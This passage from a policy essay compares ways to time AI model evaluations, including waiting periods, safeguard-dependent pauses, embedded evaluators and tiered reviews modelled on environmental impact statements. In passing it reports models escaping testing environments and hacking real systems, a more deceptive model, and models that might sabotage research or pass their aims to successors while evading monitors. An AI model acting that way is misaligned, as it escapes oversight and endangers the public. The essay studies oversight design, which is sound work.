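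This episode gave government officials power to delay, with no fixed end date. It might also help a company's own evaluators if a government tester raises a concern that their managers rejected, much as a state wildlife department can back up a federal biologist. But the government sees the model near the end of its development, and the order's classified tests are about cyber capabilities, so they would give less support to an evaluator who thinks the model deceives its users.

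Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted mandatory testing, covering biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

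In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not released the framework, so the public did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Evaluators and managers may not have read it either, which would make it hard for an evaluator to hold a manager to its rules.

### Waits before a model helps to build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law for AI companies at or near the frontier. One of its five principles is a waiting period that begins well before any public launch. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which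 then do the same.

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the difference shows the pressure AI companies face from investors and rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

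The table compares these waits with the government's access period and two proposals from researchers.

| Rule or proposal | Length | When the clock starts | What it blocks | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | up to 30 days | when the government gets access | release to other partners, if the developer takes part | the developer can decline |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | when training ends | research to make later models more capable | Anthropic |
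| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | when training ends | the same kind of research | an agency could lengthen it |
| Proposal by annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | when the developer registers a checkpoint | all internal use except safety testing | an auditor, in an emergency |
| AI Futures Project's lag | about nine months | when training ends | any help with AI research and development | regulators could exempt safety work |

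Anthropic's wait has two important gaps. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the wait when it became expensive. The wait also covers only one kind of work, so employees could still give the model other jobs inside the company during the 14 days unless another rule stopped them. Safety and security staff can use the model from the start, which is sensible because they need to test it.

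The proposal by annawang would close the second gap. Before employees could use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer would have to send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short code calculated from its exact weights. If anyone changed the weights, the code would no longer match, so a company couldn't test one version and then deploy another. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly treated a family as exempt would pay a penalty.

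Under this proposal, an auditor could release one named checkpoint early, but only to deal with a specific incident. For example, a developer might need a corrected model to counter one that was already causing damage. A legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the exception. This exception is much narrower than a company's right to end its own experiment, and people outside the company would decide whether to allow it.

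The longest wait is an option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Under this option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model would have about 18 percent of the newest model's time horizon (1 ÷ 2^2.5). The paper followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI.

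A nine-month lag would probably let the public use a model before it worked on its successors, the reverse of what happened with Mythos. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims. But auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them, so evaluators could lose one of their best tools because of other people's misconduct.

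### What an evaluator can do during a wait

Fourteen days is enough for automated benchmarks, long autonomous tasks and a first attempt by experts to misuse the model. It might also be enough for one quick repair and retest. An uplift trial in a laboratory would take longer, possibly more than 90 days. annawang suggests lengthening the wait over time because more capable models have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks.

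A longer wait doesn't automatically give evaluators more working time. Suppose that a company registers a new checkpoint every week and has ten evaluators:

- With a 14-day wait, two checkpoints are waiting at any time.
- With a 90-day wait, about 13 are waiting.
- In both cases, the team has 10 × 7 = 70 person-days for each new checkpoint, counting weekends.

The longer wait would still help with slow work, such as laboratory experiments, and would let evaluators concentrate on the checkpoints that differ most from earlier ones. But to test every checkpoint more thoroughly, a company would have to hire more evaluators or register checkpoints less often.

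Fixed waits also give evaluators little power once the time is up. On the fifteenth day, Anthropic's rule no longer blocks anything, even if an important test is still running. The same was true of the 30 days agencies once had to leave between a final EIS and a decision. For AI models, these waits mainly ensure that review starts before the most consequential internal use, and they give evaluators some working time if the company has enough staff.

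They also leave out harm during the tests. In summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases hacked real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Every wait in the table allows safety testing, so the company would still need a secure place to do it.

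### Pauses that last until the safeguards are ready

Amodei's essay also described delays that depend on the state of the safeguards. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. An evaluator who finds a weakness in a classifier has more influence under such a rule than during a fixed wait, because the launch stays on hold until the weakness is fixed, though managers still decide what counts as fixed.

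Anthropic separately delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The delay comes at the earliest stage, before there is a model to test or sell. Analysts can't yet assess how the model behaves, but they can still change how the company will train it and who will have access to its weights.

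Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards over the preceding months, and that more than 100 others were now moving. If 100 people work for six weeks, they contribute 600 person-weeks, or more than 11 years of one person's time. Some of that time will go into learning the new job, but the transfers may still give reviewers more working time than the 14-day wait does, and they will continue to help after January.

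In one early result, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, with its own models doing much of the searching. The count gives little indication of how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Delay puts a company with close rivals at a disadvantage. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. A law that covered every frontier company would remove much of this disadvantage, and an evaluator who asked for more time would no longer be asking executives to fall behind. Until then, Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic because customers and job candidates reward good practice, though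 competitors may instead use the six weeks to catch up.

### Are the waits long enough?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting period but wanted a longer one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he used the group's forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The median estimates were:

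| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. He estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

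Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because the wait applies to one model after another. They are still short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. These results agree well with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model.

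Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about what the time is for. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and he wants to slow down enough to make those choices carefully. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts Amodei's premise. He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

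A 60-day wait could therefore be long enough to test one model properly but far too short to solve the problem that worries Lifland. For an evaluator with a specific concern, 60 days would still be a large improvement on a week.

Critics of any longer wait commonly object that China would catch up. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using American methods. The group adds that US companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. If they slowed down and improved their security, they might even end up further ahead.

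These are one group's estimates, and nobody can test them in advance. But a wait uses up less of the lead than its full length, because the rules in the table let a company go on training new models. A 60-day wait before a model helps with research does not put the whole company 60 days behind on the day it begins. On these figures, waits of two or three months seem short enough to preserve the lead. Lifland wants many years, which, as he says, would require an agreement with China.

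Other ways of slowing AI would give evaluators less of a role. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares waits with limits on the share of a company's computing power that can go into making models more capable. It concludes that such limits are about as good as waits or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. A limit on computing power applies whatever an evaluator finds. It could still help the evaluator indirectly, because the AI Futures Project would also have companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and publish the results.

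### Releasing a model as a way to test it

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's wait but would start it later. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a company should not use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Public use would show developers how well their attempts to align the model had worked in practice, and would let governments and citizens see how fast AI was advancing. Brinton similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, though he says this would not be enough on its own.

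Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building the next one. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, he reasons, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging the training of its successor. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Public releases take a lot of extra work, such as building filters and dealing with legal questions, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less and less reason to do it.

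This argument is convincing for dangers that come from the model's own aims, but less so for misuse. A company has fewer employees than public users, and it knows who they are. A model that would give useful advice to one terrorist among a hundred million users might be safe with 3,000 employees, at least in that respect.

The main difficulty for analysts is when the waiting period starts. Amodei's proposal lets testing and waiting happen at the same time, so 60 days of tests fit inside a 60-day wait. Patel's 90-day wait begins only at launch, so a company that first spent 60 days on testing would have to wait 150 days in total before it could use the model for research. It could shorten that total by a day for each day of testing it cut. Patel says companies should take the time to build safeguards and make sure their models are honest, but his rule would need a minimum testing period to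 make that likely.

The rule would give analysts better evidence about the next model but weaken their position before the current one launches. That trade-off could be good for mild harms, which a company can correct quickly, but bad for a cyberattack or a stolen model.

### Reviews that do not depend on a launch

A company can also review its models at regular intervals or at fixed points in their development. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, also covered models that the company used internally. Evaluators who contribute to such a report can raise a problem with a model that the company may never sell. They can follow a problem from one report to the next, whereas a system card mostly describes a single launch.

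But a regular report gives an evaluator influence only if somebody has to act on it. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, which would bring evaluators in early. The government could also block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. Lifland supports this power to block but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

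The AI Futures Project describes a stricter version. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk that a company's work would lead to a catastrophe over a fixed future period, and the government would set a limit on the average of their estimates. The group's example is a limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each company. Small monthly risks add up quickly. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

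- 3 × 18 = 54 company-months
- 1 − 0.99^54 = about 42 percent

The group acknowledges that this risk is enormous by the standards of other industries, and offers it as an example of what the US might achieve alone. Such a limit would appeal to evaluators because their findings would change the estimate directly. If tests showed that a model was trying to pass its own aims to its successor, the company would have to withdraw or repair it to stay under the limit. But companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and it would be hard to prove an assessor wrong.

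Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Parekh compares the idea to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

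The AI Futures Project distinguishes four kinds of access an assessor might have: seeing only public information, having questions answered, searching the company's systems, and working alongside its staff. Only an assessor who works alongside staff is likely to hear about a plan while it is still an idea. That assessor can also ask for the records of a whole training run, as the company's own evaluators can.

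Embedded evaluators therefore start early and have time to work. They cannot delay a model's release unless a law or contract lets them, but they can report their findings to the public or a regulator as far as the company's confidentiality rules allow. They may also face the trade-off that Shapiro found between joining early and being free to object. A law that stopped companies from choosing or dismissing their own evaluators could help.

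When evaluators test checkpoints during training, the arrival date of the final version matters less. They can prepare difficult tests on early checkpoints, see which results are changing, and save their last few days for the filters and the final model. annawang decided against requiring companies to pause training while a checkpoint waits for review, partly because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints. Improvements in training methods would also accumulate during a pause, and the company could apply them all at once when it resumed.

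This choice is reasonable if evaluators mainly need evidence, but poor if the training itself is dangerous, because the next checkpoint will already exist by the time they finish testing the current one. They then need a rule like OpenAI's, under which staff pause the run when a security monitor raises an alarm.

### How agencies reuse an environmental study

Environmental agencies have long had to decide when one study can cover several decisions. In a tiered review, an agency first writes a broad EIS on a programme, then relies on it in shorter studies of individual projects. In 2012, the Interior Department finished a broad EIS on solar power on public land in six southwestern states. The department identified 17 zones that suited large solar projects, and staff who later reviewed a project in one of them did not have to begin by asking whether solar panels belonged there.

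The broad study lets specialists influence where projects go. A biologist can keep a whole valley out of a solar zone before any company has paid for engineering work there. The later study can then focus on the site, and it can be quick. The department said it reviewed the first projects in a Nevada zone in less than ten months.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 let agencies rely on a broad study for five years without reviewing its analysis again, unless substantial new circumstances or information emerged about how serious the harm would be. After five years, an agency had to re-examine the analysis and its assumptions before relying on the study again.

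Agencies use a supplemental EIS when something changes after they write the original. The Council on Environmental Quality's former rules required one if the agency made substantial changes to the proposal that affected the environment, or if significant new information appeared. The supplement could cover only the change, as the owl review did, so specialists did not have to redo the rest of the analysis.

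The agency usually decides whether new information is significant enough to require a supplement. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam relied partly on an internal memo in which two scientists at Oregon's fish and wildlife department suggested that the dam would harm fishing downstream. The Army Corps of Engineers decided that neither the memo nor a new soil survey required another supplement, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision. The Court said that an agency must take a hard look at new information but need not write a supplement every time some comes to light, because it might then never reach a decision.

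### One study for a family of AI models

AI companies could divide their reviews in a similar way. A broad study would cover what successive models have in common, such as the training methods, the security of the company's systems, the monitoring of internal use and the main ways people could misuse the models. It would also set limits within which its conclusions held, such as a maximum score on a test of cyberattacks. For each new model, a shorter study would check whether the model stayed within those limits and whether its filters worked.

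Suppose that the broad study takes a team 16 weeks and the study of each model takes four. A company that launches a leading model every ten weeks releases about five a year:

- Full review of every model: 5 × (16 + 4) = 100 team-weeks
- One broad study and five short ones: 16 + (5 × 4) = 36 team-weeks
- The same, with a second broad study for one unusual model: 36 + 16 = 52 team-weeks

One team could do the second or third of these in a year, but the first would take two teams. The team could also finish most of the broad study before the next model was ready, while no launch date was close. The saving depends on how many models are similar, and on managers not using it as a reason to cut the team.

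The hardest part is deciding when a new model needs more than the short study. The table lists some possible rules, with examples from 2026.

| What has changed | Study needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes, with all results inside the limits | short study of the final version | the May update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which improved its style |
| A known problem has become worse | supplement on that problem | GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor |
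| The model can do something newly dangerous, or has become much harder to monitor | new broad study | GPT-6 Astra, with its critical cyber capabilities and greater control over its chain of thought |
| The company wants to use the model in a riskier way | supplement before that use begins | Mythos Preview, when most Anthropic employees first got access |

Version numbers are a poor guide to these differences. GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Astra have similar names, but OpenAI decided to launch only one of them. A company could also avoid a new broad study by splitting a large improvement into several small ones, each just within the limits. To prevent this, evaluators should compare every model with the last one that had a full study, not with its immediate predecessor. annawang's rule uses a similar baseline, the last model to complete its wait.

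The broad study would need to stay valid for much less than five years, because at the current pace one company would release about 26 leading models in that time. A review after every two or three launches would be more realistic, and an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face should trigger an earlier one.

Tiering can also leave a difficult question unanswered in both documents. A broad EIS may leave the effects on a particular stream to the later project study, which may then treat the choice of location as settled. Similarly, an AI company's broad study could leave a rare form of sabotage to tests on the final model, and the short study could then treat it as a general research problem. The broad study should therefore list every question it postpones, who must answer it, and before which decision.

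The power these rules give evaluators depends on who decides that a model has left its family. If executives decide, an evaluator in the position of the Oregon scientists can write a memo but can't require a new study. If an embedded evaluator or an outside auditor decides, they could require one in response to the same memo, and the company could not train the model further, use it or release it until the study was done.
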